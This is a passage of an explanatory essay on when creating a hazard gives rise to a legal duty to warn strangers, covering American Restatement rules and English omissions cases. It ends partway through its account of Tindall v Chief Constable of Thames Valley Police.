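# Creating a hazard as the ground of a legal duty to warn strangers

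## No general duty to rescue or warn a stranger

In the common law, the judge-made law of England, the United States and most former English colonies, a person who sees a stranger heading into danger usually has no legal duty to warn them. This often changes if the person created the danger. Someone who digs a hole in a road, or whose truck flattens a traffic sign, may have to warn strangers of the danger and may have to pay them damages if he doesn't. Judges and scholars disagree about how far this duty extends and what justifies it, but most of their arguments start from the general rule that there is no duty to help a stranger.

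*There's No Such Thing as Affirmative Duty* (Abraham and Kendrick, 2019) opens with a pedestrian who steps suddenly into a city street. The driver of an oncoming car must take reasonable care to avoid hitting her. But American tort law, under which injured people sue for compensation, imposes no duty on a bystander who sees her step out, even though a shout would have stopped her.

Lawyers traditionally explain this by distinguishing misfeasance, which is harming someone by acting badly, from nonfeasance, which is failing to help someone. The driver commits misfeasance and the bystander only nonfeasance. But the driver's fault may also be a failure to act, since he did not brake. Weinrib (1980), in *The Case for a Duty to Rescue*, compares that driver with a man who refuses to throw a rope within his reach to someone drowning in a pool. Both men failed to act, and in both cases the victim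 would have escaped if they had acted. Weinrib distinguishes them by how the danger arose. The pedestrian was in danger because the driver was driving, whereas the danger of drowning existed whether or not the man with the rope turned up. On his test, a case is misfeasance if the defendant took part in creating the risk, even if he was not at fault.

Weinrib's example is Newton v Ellis, an English case of 1855. The defendant had dug a hole in a highway and left it unlit, and the plaintiff had an accident there in his carriage at night. The defendant argued that the complaint was really about the missing light, a mere omission. The judges treated the digging and the failure to light the hole as one act. Otherwise, Weinrib points out, the man who dug the hole would have been in the same legal position as everyone else.

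The American Law Institute took a similar position in the third edition of its Restatement, an influential summary of US common law that binds only where a court adopts it. Its drafters wrote that the proper question is whether the actor's "entire conduct" created a risk of harm. Abraham and Kendrick doubt that courts can apply this consistently. If an intruder gets through a badly locked door and attacks a tenant, a court could find that the landlord created a risk by running a building with bad locks, or that he merely failed to protect the tenant from a criminal. American courts have given both answers on much the same facts, and under the older common law they held that the landlord had no duty at all. The objection is strongest where a third person does the harm, because in cases such as an unlit hole it is usually clear who created the risk.

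### Duty and breach

Most claims of this kind are negligence claims. The claimant must prove that the defendant owed her a duty of care (a legal obligation to take reasonable care towards her), that he breached the duty by taking less care than it required, that the breach caused her harm, and that she suffered damage of a kind the courts compensate. Some American textbooks divide causation into two questions, whether the breach in fact led to the harm and whether the harm was close enough to the risk for liability to be fair (proximate cause).

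Duty concerns a kind of situation, such as whether drivers owe care to pedestrians, while breach concerns particular conduct, such as whether this driver braked soon enough. In American courts the judge normally decides duty and leaves breach to the jury, so a ruling that there was no duty can end a case before any witness testifies, however badly the defendant behaved. As the court said in *Hughes v. Boston & Maine Railroad*, "Where there is no duty there is no negligence". Courts do not always keep the questions separate. When customers sue a business over an attack by a criminal, some judges hold that the business had no duty. Abraham and Kendrick suggest that these judges may really mean that the missing precaution cost too much (no breach) or that nobody could have foreseen the attack (no proximate cause).

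### Section 314 and two cases

The usual statement of the rule is section 314 of the Second Restatement, published in 1965. Under it, the fact that a person realises, or should realise, that someone else needs his help or protection "does not of itself" give him a duty to act. Knowledge of the danger alone is therefore never enough, and a claimant has to show some other ground for the duty.

New Hampshire's highest court had reached the same position in the nineteenth century, in a case about an eight-year-old boy who neither spoke nor understood English. In March 1886 he went into the spinning room of a mill where his thirteen-year-old brother worked, to learn the job, and caught his hand in the gears. A jury found for him. The court set the verdict aside in 1897, according to OpenJurist's *69 N.H*, an online copy of the state's law reports, though some writers give the year as 1898. The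 boy was a trespasser and the machines were in good order. The only fault alleged was that the company had not put him out by force when it knew, or had reason to know, that he could not understand an order to leave.

In *Buch v. Amory Manufacturing Co*, Chief Justice Carpenter was willing to assume that the boy could not appreciate the danger, but he still found no duty. He imagined a man beside a railway who sees a car approaching a two-year-old on the track and could lift the child clear in perfect safety. If the man does nothing, Carpenter wrote, he may deserve to be called "a moral monster", but he is not liable in damages.

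*Yania v. Bigan*, a Pennsylvania case often taught to first-year law students, is harsher. John Bigan ran a strip mine and had cut a trench on his land with walls 16 to 18 feet high and 8 to 10 feet of water at the bottom. In September 1957 Joseph Yania, who ran another strip mine, came to discuss business, and Bigan asked him to help start a pump. Yania jumped from the top of the wall into the water and drowned. His widow sued. Bigan argued that her claim failed in law even if every fact she alleged was true, so the court had to assume that he had taunted Yania into jumping and then made no effort to save him.

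Justice Jones (1959), in *Yania v. Bigan*, rejected every ground of the claim. Taunting a small child might be negligent, but Yania was 33 and in full possession of his faculties. A landowner had to make hidden dangers safe for a business visitor or warn him of them, but the water was as obvious to Yania as it was to Bigan. Bigan had a moral duty to rescue Yania, but no legal duty unless he was himself "legally responsible, in whole or in part", for putting Yania in peril.

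Neither defendant was a bystander, although lawyers cite both cases to show that bystanders owe nothing. The company ran the gears, and Bigan had dug the trench. Carpenter thought this made no difference to what the company owed a trespasser. He compared a child meddling with a neighbour's windmill to a child meddling with Carpenter's own, and saw no extra obligation in the second case. Jones accepted that responsibility for the danger could matter, but he did not think that digging the trench made Bigan responsible for a grown man's decision to jump into it. Both judges therefore gave considerable weight to how the victim came to be there, and neither decision settles what a person owes to a stranger who encounters his hazard without trespassing or choosing it.

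### Why silence counts as a failure to rescue

A warning takes only a few words and no physical intervention, yet courts have treated it like a rescue. Carpenter quoted an English judgment, Gautret v Egerton, that even a spiteful man is not liable if he sees another running into danger and "merely omits to warn him". Section 314 likewise covers any action that someone needs for "aid or protection", which includes a shouted warning.

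The reasoning follows from Weinrib's distinction between misfeasance and nonfeasance. A bystander who keeps quiet withholds something useful but does not add to the danger the other person already faced. In Weinrib's example, refusing to throw a rope is nonfeasance, but interfering by hiding the rope so that nobody else can throw it is misfeasance.

The law treats silence differently when the silent person is the source of the danger. The drafters of the Third Restatement gave the example of a manufacturer who fails to warn about a hidden danger in its product. They wrote that this is not nonfeasance, because the manufacturer's whole conduct, including selling the product, created the risk. A neighbour who knew of the defect and withheld the same information from the same person would have done nothing wrong in law.

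### The reasons for the rule

Part of the explanation is historical. According to the Second Restatement, early common-law courts held people liable for injuries they inflicted by a positive act, with little regard even to fault, but were too busy with flagrant misbehaviour to deal with people who had merely done nothing. This history helps explain the rule's origin but does not justify keeping it.

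Bohlen (1908), in *The Moral Duty to Aid Others as a Basis of Tort Liability*, gave the classic defence of the distinction between misfeasance and nonfeasance. Abraham and Kendrick quote his view that there is "no distinction more deeply rooted in the common law", and Weinrib sets out the two differences on which he relied. Misfeasance is active and nonfeasance is passive, and misfeasance leaves the victim worse off than before, while nonfeasance only fails to make her better off. Weinrib thinks the second difference needs more analysis than Bohlen gave it. "Worse off" requires a baseline, and Bohlen seems to have used the victim's position just before the accident. Courts have since awarded damages for profits that a business had not yet made, and for injuries before birth that stopped a limb from forming, although in neither case did the claimant lose something they once had.

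The developed argument from liberty came later. Weinrib takes it from the American law professor Richard Epstein, who wrote in 1973 that causing harm should be the only ground of liability in tort. In his view, courts may compel a person to pay for harm he caused, but helping people in need should come only from the appropriate motives and never from compulsion. If someone refuses to help, others may condemn him but may not sue him. Epstein granted that some refusals are outrageous, but denied that a legal system is outrageous because it does not punish them.

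Weinrib's answer begins with that concession. Epstein claimed to be describing ordinary morality, and ordinary morality condemns the man with the rope who does not throw it. People do not usually blame someone for failing to be a hero, so the fact that they blame this man suggests that throwing the rope was his duty, not something beyond it. If causing harm were the only ground of liability, it would also be hard to explain duties that rest on a relationship, such as the common law duty of a ship's captain to try to save a sailor who falls overboard.

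Weinrib wants judges to replace the no-duty rule with a duty of easy rescue. It would apply in an emergency, when one person could remove the danger to another without significant sacrifice. This is much narrower than the driver's duty, which applies on every ordinary journey and can be expensive to meet. He argues that the courts were already moving in this direction, since they had been recognising more relationships that carry a duty to help and had become generous to rescuers who got hurt. He thinks both of the main traditions in moral philosophy, the utilitarian and the Kantian, could support the change.

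Some of the replies are practical. If many people on a beach ignore a drowning swimmer, it seems unfair to make one of them pay. Weinrib says that courts can treat this like a case involving several careless drivers, by letting the one who pays recover a share from the others. That works if somebody knows who was on the beach, but finding out will often be difficult. *Understanding the Absence of a Duty to Reasonably Rescue in American Tort Law* concedes that the no-duty rule is out of step with conventional morality, but defends it on practical grounds by weighing the likely benefits of a duty against its likely drawbacks. Economists have suggested that a duty might lead strong swimmers to avoid places where they could have to save someone.

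Other critics accept the moral case for rescue but reject damages as the remedy. Anthony D'Amato, whom Weinrib cites, agreed with Epstein about damages but thought that failing to rescue should be a crime. Benson (2010) returns to Bohlen and defends misfeasance as a central organising idea of all private law. If that is right, a duty to rescue would be a much bigger change than Weinrib supposes.

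Weinrib makes a stronger moral argument than Epstein, but he has not persuaded the courts. According to *Foundations of the Duty to Rescue*, tort law and criminal law still generally impose no duty to rescue, although judges have steadily widened the exceptions. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The Duty To Rescue, or How Kind Are Strangers?* (2009) adds that this rule prevails in most of the United States and is not popular. Legislatures have done a little more. Some civil-law countries, whose law rests on codes, can jail a person for failing to help. Vermont also imposes a general duty, though Melkevik (2018), in *Against Samaritan Laws*, calls its statute toothless because the maximum penalty is a $100 fine. Yeager (1993), in *A Radical Community of Aid*, surveyed prosecutors in the American states with such laws and found only a few litigated cases.

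### The exceptions

American lawyers call a duty to take positive steps to protect or warn someone an affirmative duty, and they recognise it in a few standard situations:

- A special relationship links the parties, as it does an innkeeper and a guest or a school and a pupil.
- The defendant has undertaken to help, and the other person relies on him or ends up worse off when he does it carelessly.
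- The defendant's own earlier conduct created the risk, as when a driver's car stalls in the middle of the road.

Bohlen doubted in 1908 that the last of these existed where the defendant was blameless. In the concluding part of *The Moral Duty to Aid Others as a Basis of Tort Liability*, he reviewed the decisions that came closest to requiring a person to remove a peril he had innocently created, and in all but one he found another ground for the plaintiff's success. The Third Restatement now includes the duty in section 39, the continuing-risk rule. Under that rule, a driver whose car stalls through no fault of his own must take reasonable care to protect traffic approaching from behind.

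## How creating a danger gives rise to a duty in American law

All three Restatements include a duty for people who have created a danger, even innocently. In the First Restatement (1934), this duty appears in section 321. It applies to someone who had no reason to think his act unreasonably risky when he acted, but who later realises, or should realise, that it is, because circumstances have changed or he has learned more. He must then take reasonable care to "prevent the risk from taking effect".

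In Jotwell, an online journal in which law professors review recent scholarship, Nora Freeman Engstrom adapts an illustration about a borrowed car. On a Friday afternoon Mel lends his car to his neighbour Fielding, reasonably believing that it is in good repair. That evening Mel's wife mentions that the brakes were sluggish when she drove it earlier that day. Mel doesn't tell Fielding, and on Saturday the brakes fail and Fielding crashes. Mel did nothing wrong by lending the car, but he may have to pay damages because he didn't warn Fielding after he learned about the brakes.

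The Second Restatement shortened section 321 in 1965 but kept its substance. Section 322 is a separate rule for a person who has already caused an injury. If he knows, or has reason to know, that his conduct has left someone helpless and in danger of further harm, he must take reasonable care to prevent that harm. This duty applies whether his conduct was "tortious or innocent", that is, whether or not tort law would make him liable for it. The two sections cover different situations, although Engstrom's review treats section 322 as the successor to the 1934 rule. Mel's silence about the brakes falls under section 321, while section 322 covers a driver who leaves the person he has just run over lying in the road.

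The Kansas Supreme Court had taken the opposite view of such cases in 1903, in *Union Pacific Railway v. Cappier*. A railway car ran over a trespasser, severing an arm and a leg, and he bled to death. His mother sued, arguing that the railway's employees should have done more to help him, and she won at trial. The Kansas court reversed, holding that because the company was not at fault for the accident, its employees had no greater legal duty to help the man than anyone else had. Under section 322, the railway could not have escaped a duty merely by showing that the accident was not its fault.

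The Third Restatement replaced both rules with section 39, the continuing-risk rule, published in 2012. Schwartz and Appel (2011), in *Reshaping the Traditional Limits of Affirmative Duties under the Third Restatement*, describe it as a combination of sections 321 and 322. It applies to a person whose earlier conduct, tortious or not, created a continuing risk of physical harm "of a type characteristic of the conduct". That person must take reasonable care to prevent or minimise the harm.

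### The parts of section 39

The duty depends on the actor's earlier conduct, which need not have been wrongful. The Third Restatement keeps an example from the Second in which a golfer hits a ball and someone suddenly appears in its path. The golfer was not careless when he swung, but he now owes that person reasonable care, which presumably means shouting. In another example, a driver who has collided with another car must take reasonable care to prevent further harm to the other driver, whether or not he caused the collision by negligence. The Third Restatement thus rejects the Kansas court's answer in *Cappier*, which involved the same kind of situation.

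The risk must also continue after the act, whether for the few seconds that a golf ball is in the air or for years. In *Tresemer v. Barke* (1978), a California appeal court considered the case of a doctor who had fitted a patient with a Dalkon Shield, an intrauterine contraceptive device, before its dangers came to light. Jotwell cites the case as authority that such a doctor must warn the patient once the risks become apparent. Without this rule, a doctor who fitted the device with proper care and did nothing afterwards would presumably not be liable. Under a separate Restatement on products, manufacturers have a similar but limited duty if a significant danger emerges after they have sold a product. Neither example involves strangers, since a doctor's relationship with his patient can carry duties of its own, and a manufacturer has at least supplied the buyer with its product.

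The Third Restatement defines physical harm as injury to a person's body or damage to land or other tangible property, so a person who has lost only money cannot rely on section 39. The 1934 version covered only bodily harm.

The requirement of a characteristic risk limits the duty to the kind of harm that the conduct ordinarily threatens. In the drafters' illustration, Bill takes his friend Mike to a basketball game. Distracted by his team's heavy defeat, Mike falls down several rows of stairs on the way out and is seriously injured. Bill's invitation is a factual cause of the injury, because Mike would not otherwise have been on those stairs. But section 39 does not require Bill to help him, because a fall on the stairs is not a characteristic risk of inviting someone to a game.

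The result seems right, but it depends on how one describes Bill's conduct. A fall looks like a coincidence if he took a friend to a sports event, but much less so if he took an excitable fan to an arena with steep stairs. The Restatement gives little guidance on choosing between these descriptions, and courts would probably choose the one that fits the outcome they prefer. The limit works better where the danger is physically part of what the defendant made or left behind. Drowning is a characteristic risk of a deep trench half full of water. A court that applied section 39 to the facts of *Yania v. Bigan* might therefore have required Bigan to take reasonable care once Yania was in the water, even though Bigan did not have to warn him of a danger in plain view.

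### From an innocent stall to an unwarned driver

The clearest illustration of the duty to strangers is the South Carolina Supreme Court's *Montgomery v. National Convoy & Trucking Co* (1938). On 1 December 1936, rain and sleet had left ice on parts of the main road between Charlotte and Spartanburg. A National Convoy truck heading towards Charlotte stalled on a long hill and started to slide backwards. The crew jackknifed it to stop it, which blocked their side of the road, then put out a flare behind it and went for help. A heavily loaded truck belonging to another company, Frank G. North, tried to pass with its left wheels off the pavement. It also stalled, and its driver had to jackknife it too. The two trucks now blocked the whole road.

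About fifteen minutes later Bessie Montgomery's car, driven by her chauffeur, approached from the other direction. She had tried to buy tyre chains in Charlotte but could not find any that fitted. The car came round a curve at the top of the hill at no more than 20 miles an hour, and its headlights lit the trucks only when they were about 51 feet away. The chauffeur braked and put the car into reverse, but it slid down the ice and hit the North truck. Montgomery was hurt, and a jury awarded her $3,000 against the two companies.

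The companies argued that the ice was an act of God and the collision unavoidable. The court upheld the verdict without finding that anyone had been careless in blocking the road. It said the companies were liable even without such carelessness if they had failed to give a warning where it could reasonably be expected to work. The crews knew, or had every reason to know, that no car could stop on the ice once it had passed the crest, however slowly it was going. There was evidence of lights and flares at the trucks, but by the time a driver saw them it was too late to stop. Someone needed to stand at the top of the hill or put a flare there. Several people had gathered at the trucks, but nobody had asked any of them to flag down traffic. The court thought the danger so obvious that the jury could have found the failure to warn wilful.

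The companies could not blame the weather unless it was the sole cause of the accident, and the jury could find that the lack of a warning was also a cause. National Convoy argued separately that something else had intervened between its conduct and the collision, because the North truck had closed the southbound lane. The court held that National Convoy's position was no different from North's.

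The weakest part of the judgment is its explanation of why the companies owed a duty. The court said that they had recognised the duty by putting out flares and leaving their lights on, and that nobody could dispute it. But people often take precautions that the law does not require. The court found better support in *Pender v. National Convoy & Trucking Co*, an earlier North Carolina case against the same company. A driver had been turning a truck and trailer near a curve when the wheels stuck in soft ground, leaving the road blocked. Justice Connor held that once the driver found he could not move the truck, he owed reasonable care to everyone approaching it. It did not matter that he did not know who they were, because anyone who came round the curve would face the same danger. South Carolina judges have since cited their state Supreme Court's 1938 decision alongside sections 321 and 322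 of the Second Restatement, although the decision itself did not mention section 321.

### When silence is a breach

Even if section 39 applies, the claimant must show that the defendant did not take reasonable care. A driver whose car has stalled might do nothing and still not be liable. Jotwell gives the example of road conditions that make it reasonable for a stranded motorist to stay where he is.

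Section 18 of the Third Restatement covers warnings. A person whose conduct creates a risk can be negligent by failing to warn if he knows or has reason to know both that the risk exists and that the people who encounter it will be unaware of it, and if a warning might have reduced the danger. "Reason to know" is slightly less demanding than "should know". In the Second Restatement's definitions, a person has reason to know something if the facts he already has would lead a reasonable person to infer it, whereas "should know" can require him to go and find out.

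The truck crews in *Montgomery* met all of these conditions. They knew that the road was blocked and icy and that drivers coming over the hill could not see the trucks, and a flare at the crest would probably have worked. Bigan, by contrast, had no reason to think that Yania did not know about the water he was about to jump into.

Section 18 applies only if a warning has some prospect of helping. A defendant therefore cannot excuse his silence by saying that many drivers would have ignored him. Even after a warning, reasonable care may require the person to do more if some danger foreseeably remains. For example, someone who has put a flare at the top of an icy hill may still have to get his truck off the road if he can.

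### Sections 7 and 37

Section 39 sits in a slightly odd place in the Third Restatement. Under section 7, a person whose conduct creates a risk of physical harm ordinarily has a duty to take reasonable care, though a court can limit or deny that duty for a whole class of cases if it can state a principle or policy that justifies doing so. Under section 37, a person whose conduct has not created a risk has no duty unless one of the affirmative duties in sections 38 to 44 applies. Section 39 is one of those affirmative duties, but it applies only to people whose conduct has created a risk.

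Whether someone has created a risk therefore determines which part of the Restatement applies to him, but the drafters never defined what creating a risk means. In *The Risk Architecture of the Restatement (Third) of Torts* (2009), Stapleton derives a definition from the examples in a 2005 draft. She concludes that conduct creates a risk if it is an affirmative act that leaves other people in more physical danger in total than they would have faced without it. A bystander who leaves a baby to drown in a puddle does not create a risk, even though the baby would have lived if he had acted. A driver who fails to brake does create one, because the failure is part of driving, which is an affirmative act. The definition also covers acts that expose people to dangers from elsewhere, such as a doctor's advice to take up skiing if the patient is then caught in an avalanche. Stapleton considers the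 inclusion of such cases in section 7 important and controversial, and regrets that the drafters did not signal it there.

A person can create a risk without knowing about it. Stapleton gives the example of someone in 1609 who lightly touches another person's hand. No one at the time could have known that this might pass on an infection, but it increased the other person's risk. The drafters took the same view in their commentary on section 39. An actor can have the duty without knowing that his conduct was dangerous, but he cannot breach it until a reasonable person could have foreseen the risk. Under the older section 321, the duty began only when the actor realised, or should have realised, that there was a danger. Most cases would come out the same way under either section, since Mel could not have warned Fielding about the brakes before hearing about them. The difference is that foreseeability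 is now a question of breach rather than duty.

Stapleton's definition makes section 7 so broad that it is hard to see what section 39 adds. A person who gives his neighbour a tin of contaminated food creates a risk under section 7, even if the neighbour does not open it for years. The drafters admitted that the general duty in section 7 might already include the duty in section 39, but explained that courts mostly use section 39 when a single blameless act causes harm some time later. Schwartz and Appel agree that such cases justify treating section 39 separately, because by then the actor is no longer doing anything that creates the risk.

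Stapleton shows why the timing can matter with the example of a shopkeeper who carefully locks his gun in a box on a high shelf in 2001 and then does nothing with it for years. He clearly has a duty of care while he is putting it away. If the duty in section 7 applied only to that act, it would be hard to explain any later duty, yet Stapleton has no doubt that a court would find one. Section 39 explains the later duty, but only if a court accepts that storing the gun created a continuing risk.

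### Whether this is just ordinary negligence

Abraham and Kendrick argue that it is a mistake to treat affirmative duties as a separate category. On their account, these duties, including the duty based on prior conduct, are conventional negligence duties. A landlord who must provide decent locks and a driver who must brake both have to anticipate a danger and take precautions against it, so calling only the landlord's duty "affirmative" does not mark a real difference.

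For hazards like a blocked road, there is a good case that courts have little need for a special rule about people who create dangers, provided they look at the whole of what the defendant did. The judges in *Montgomery* started from the proposition that a person can be negligent by failing to act as well as by acting, and then asked what careful truck drivers would have done. They did not treat the duty to warn as an exception. The judges in *Newton v. Ellis* had reasoned similarly about an unlit hole.

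But courts do not always look at the whole course of conduct. The Kansas court in *Cappier* separated the accident from what happened next. Once it had found the accident blameless, it saw the railway's employees as bystanders who happened to be near an injured man. A rule that expressly covers blameless conduct prevents this reasoning. Section 39 is also limited to risks characteristic of the conduct, a limit that section 7 lacks. If ordinary negligence were the only test, Mike could argue that Bill had made a fall more likely by taking him to an arena with stairs, and therefore owed him care from then on. A court would need another way to reject that claim, and would probably arrive at something very like the characteristic-risk limit.

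*The Paradox of Continuing Risk* (2025), the article by Cardi, Jenne and Villarreal that Engstrom reviewed, examines how often American courts use the continuing-risk rule. The draft she reviewed put the number of jurisdictions that had adopted the rule at 32, and the published version puts it at 31. This count does not show general acceptance, because it includes any jurisdiction where at least one court has applied the rule and none has rejected it. According to Jotwell, courts cite the rule frequently only in Texas and West Virginia. In all the other jurisdictions, fewer than ten cases have relied on it.

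The study found numerous cases in which the rule would clearly have given the defendant a duty. In many of them the parties and judges argued about duty at length, and nobody mentioned the rule. These long arguments suggest that ordinary negligence principles had not made the duty obvious, so a supporter of Abraham and Kendrick could not easily explain the omission by saying that the courts, as in *Montgomery*, didn't need the rule. Abraham and Kendrick may well be right that a single principle explains these cases, but lawyers who rely on it alone do not always notice that it applies.

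Cardi and his co-authors suggest that some judges and lawyers don't know the rule. Lawyers then don't argue it, so courts don't apply it, and it becomes even less familiar. Another explanation is that judges find the rule too vague and open-ended. Most negligence cases involve a defendant who contributed to a risk in some way, so a broad reading would give almost every defendant a duty to warn or rescue. Cardi and his co-authors propose a further limit that might make courts more willing to apply the rule. Engstrom thinks that the Third Restatement's version already has clear and workable limits, and that judges may not have noticed them. The basketball example gives some reason to doubt that the existing limit is as clear as she believes.

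### Whether the Third Restatement goes too far

Defence lawyers have accused the Third Restatement's drafters of presenting new liability as a summary of old law. In April 2010 Michael Green, one of the drafters, and Larry Stewart, a former president of the main association of claimants' lawyers, published an article presenting the Restatement to trial lawyers as a set of "tools", some of which came from the chapter on affirmative duties. Schwartz and Appel, who worked at the law firm Shook, Hardy & Bacon, replied that drafters had traditionally avoided any appearance of taking sides, and that each rule should rest on existing cases. They argued that parts of the chapter pushed affirmative duties into "new and uncharted territory" and urged courts not to adopt those parts. They noted, for instance, that section 38, which allows courts to base a duty on a statute, had no counterpart in the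 earlier Restatements, and that section 40 leaves its list of special relationships open.

They did not make this complaint about section 39, which they described as a return to familiar ground. That is a significant concession, because these lawyers were looking for examples of overreach. Since 1934, the Restatement had included a duty to deal with a danger one has created, and *Montgomery* was decided four years later. The Third Restatement loosened the rule by applying the duty regardless of what the actor could have known, but it also required a characteristic risk, which section 321 had not.

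Courts have objected much more to section 7. Steenson reports in *Close Encounters of the Third Kind* that Delaware, Indiana and Kansas have expressly rejected the Third Restatement's approach to duty, under which foreseeability counts only towards breach. Arizona's highest court also refused to adopt section 7, in a case about asbestos carried home from work.

Since judges decide duty and juries usually decide breach, this approach takes foreseeability away from the judge. *UDR Texas Properties v. Petrie*, a 2017 Texas case, shows how much a judge may decide where foreseeability is still part of duty. A visitor who was assaulted and robbed at an apartment complex sued the owner. The trial judge held a two-day hearing with opposing experts before ruling that there was no duty, and the state's supreme court upheld that ruling. Justice Willett agreed with the result but worried that judges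 in such cases were answering questions that normally belong to the jury.

Delaware's Supreme Court went further than the others in *Riedel v. ICI Americas* (2009). After asking the parties for arguments about a group of provisions that included sections 7, 37 and 39, it declined to adopt any part of the new Restatement, calling its approach to creating duties "too wide a leap". Its main example was the liability of bars for harm done by drunk customers, which it had always left to the legislature. Steenson replies that section 7 would not have forced the court to change that policy, because courts can make exceptions for classes of cases. He is right about the text, but the court had said that such choices belong to legislators and that letting judges make exceptions did not ease its concern. Section 7 also requires a court to find a reason to deny a duty, whereas under the traditional approach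 the claimant had to find a reason to impose one.

A court can reject section 7 and still require a person to warn others about a danger that he created, because it can rely on the older sections 321 and 322. Delaware's court said that it would continue to follow the Second Restatement on duty. Texas is one of the two states where courts cite the continuing-risk rule most often, even though its judges still weigh foreseeability when they decide whether a duty exists.

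## English law on omissions and on making matters worse

English law also starts from the rule, called the omissions principle, that a person need not protect others from a danger he did not create, unless an exception applies. In *Tindall and another (Appellants) v Chief Constable of Thames Valley Police (Respondent)*, Lords Leggatt and Burrows (2024) prefer to ask whether the defendant made matters worse or only failed to confer a benefit, because they think this more illuminating than asking whether he acted or omitted to act.

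Most of the recent cases are claims against the police, but they matter for everyone else because the courts hold that a public authority is liable for negligence only where a private person would be. An officer who ignores ice on a road may fail in his public duty and face discipline for it, but a driver who skids on the ice can sue him only on a ground that would also work against a private citizen.

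### Robinson and Caparo

The UK Supreme Court settled much of the modern law in *Robinson (Appellant) v Chief Constable of West Yorkshire Police (Respondent)* (2018). In July 2008 two police officers tried to arrest a suspected drug dealer, Williams, in the centre of Huddersfield. They expected him to try to escape, but did not notice Elizabeth Robinson, aged 76, standing close by. In the struggle Williams backed into her. She fell, the three men fell on top of her, and she was hurt.

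The trial judge found the officers negligent but thought that the police were immune from such claims. The Court of Appeal also ruled against her, reasoning that Williams had caused the harm and the officers had merely failed to prevent it. It also relied on *Caparo Industries v Dickman*, a 1990 case about a company's accounts, in which the House of Lords had discussed three requirements for a duty of care: the harm must be foreseeable, the parties must be sufficiently closely connected, and it must be fair, just and reasonable to impose the duty. Lower courts had come to treat these as a test for every negligence claim, and the Court of Appeal thought that most claims about core police work would fail the third.

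In Robinson v Chief Constable of West Yorkshire Police, Lord Reed, who gave the leading judgment in the Supreme Court, said that there is no universal test for whether a duty of care exists. If earlier cases establish that a duty does or does not exist, a judge should follow them without asking whether the result is fair. Judges consider fairness separately only in novel cases. Robinson's case was not novel, because the officers had injured her by a positive act and could have foreseen the risk to people nearby. It made no difference that Williams, the suspect they were arresting, was the one who backed into her, because the officers had to take care precisely because he might struggle.

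Lord Mance agreed that the claimant should win but thought it unrealistic to deny that policy influences judges when they develop a duty. He was surely right, and Lord Reed accepted that fairness had helped to form the established rules. Lord Reed's approach helps claimants whom the defendant physically injured, because they do not have to argue about fairness, but it hurts those whom the defendant merely failed to protect, because they cannot use fairness to escape the omissions principle.

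### The formula and its four exceptions

Lord Reed adopted a summary of the omissions principle from a 2016 article by Stelios Tofaris and Sandy Steel. Under that summary, A has no duty to take care to prevent harm to B "through a source of danger not created by A" unless one of four exceptions applies. The principle therefore does not cover someone who created the danger, and a claimant can sue him without relying on an exception.

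Any duty on the creator of a danger comes from the ordinary law of negligence, since the formula only covers cases where there is no duty. Leggatt and Burrows state that a person must take care that his conduct does not put others in physical danger, if the risk is unreasonable and reasonably foreseeable. Lord Reed likewise said that the police may have to protect someone from a danger the police themselves created.

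The exceptions matter when A did not create the danger. One applies if A has assumed responsibility for protecting B, usually by a promise. In *Kent v Griffiths*, a woman having an asthma attack waited 40 minutes for an ambulance while call handlers kept saying that it would arrive within a few minutes. She stopped breathing and suffered brain damage, and the court held the ambulance service liable. But in *Michael v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2015), a woman rang the police to say that her former partner was threatening to kill her, and the call handler promised only to pass the message on. Officers came too late to save her. The Supreme Court held that the police had not assumed responsibility for her safety.

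Another exception applies if A has a special level of control over the source of danger. The leading case is *Dorset Yacht Co v Home Office* (1970). Prison officers had taken young offenders to an island in Poole Harbour for a training exercise. Seven escaped at night and damaged a yacht, and the House of Lords held that the Home Office owed the yacht's owner a duty of care. The courts have sometimes explained the case instead on the ground that the officers had created the danger by bringing the boys to the island.

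A's status may also create a duty. Tofaris and Steel argued that, under this exception, the police should owe a duty to people they know to be at special risk, because the public depends on the police for protection against violence. They accepted that *Michael* ruled this out and argued that the Supreme Court should overturn it.

The remaining exception applies if A has done something that prevents another person from protecting B. Tofaris and Steel cited no decided case as an example, and until *Tindall* it was uncertain whether the exception was good law.

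### The baseline

To decide whether the defendant made matters worse, a court has to know what to compare the outcome with. Steel (2019) pointed out this difficulty in *Rationalising Omissions Liability in Negligence*. Leggatt and Burrows answer that the court should compare it with what would have happened if the defendant had never begun the activity. Their example is a driver who parks on a hill and forgets the handbrake, so the car rolls into another vehicle. Forgetting the handbrake looks like an omission, but there would have been no damage without the driving, so the driver made matters worse.

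The same test defeats many claims about botched help. In *East Suffolk Rivers Catchment Board v Kent* (1941), a public authority took 178 days to repair a broken sea wall, a job that could have taken 14. The owner of the flooded land lost because he would have been no better off if the authority had stayed away. In *Capital & Counties v Hampshire County Council* (1997), a fire brigade turned off a building's sprinklers, and the fire spread and destroyed the building. The brigade was liable because the building would have survived if the firefighters had left the sprinklers on and done everything else the same. In two other cases decided at the same time, fire brigades had merely failed to put out fires or check for others, and they owed no duty.

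The rule is particularly hard on people who rely on warnings. In *Gorringe v Calderdale* (2004), the word "slow" painted on the road before a dangerous crest had disappeared, and a driver was seriously injured at the crest. The House of Lords held that the highway authority did not have to repaint the word merely because it had painted it once. In *Ancell v McDermott* (1993), police officers saw diesel on a road and reported it but did nothing to warn drivers, and a car then skidded on it and hit a lorry. The officers owed no duty because they had not put the diesel there. The truck crews in *Montgomery* could not have made that argument, since their own trucks were blocking the road.

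### Tindall and the displaced rescuer

At about 4.30 am on 4 March 2014, Martin Kendall's car slid on black ice on the A413 in Buckinghamshire and rolled into a ditch. He had worked for ten years gritting roads, so he knew how dangerous the ice was. Although he was in pain, he waved at passing drivers to stop or slow down. Then he rang the police, told them about the ice and waited.

Three officers arrived, put out a "police slow" sign and swept up debris. They asked for a gritter but didn't say that the matter was urgent. Kendall left in an ambulance. At 5.26 the officers left, taking the sign with them. About twenty minutes later Carl Bird lost control on the same ice and hit Malcolm Tindall's car head-on, and both men died. A disciplinary tribunal later found all three officers guilty of misconduct, and one of gross misconduct.

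Tindall's widow sued the police, who asked the court to dismiss the claim before trial, so the judges had to assume that the facts she alleged were true. The officers had not made the ice, and responding inadequately to a danger one did not create creates no duty. Her lawyers argued that the police had nevertheless made matters worse. They said Kendall would have gone on warning drivers if the police had never come, so the road was more dangerous after everyone left than it would have been without the police.

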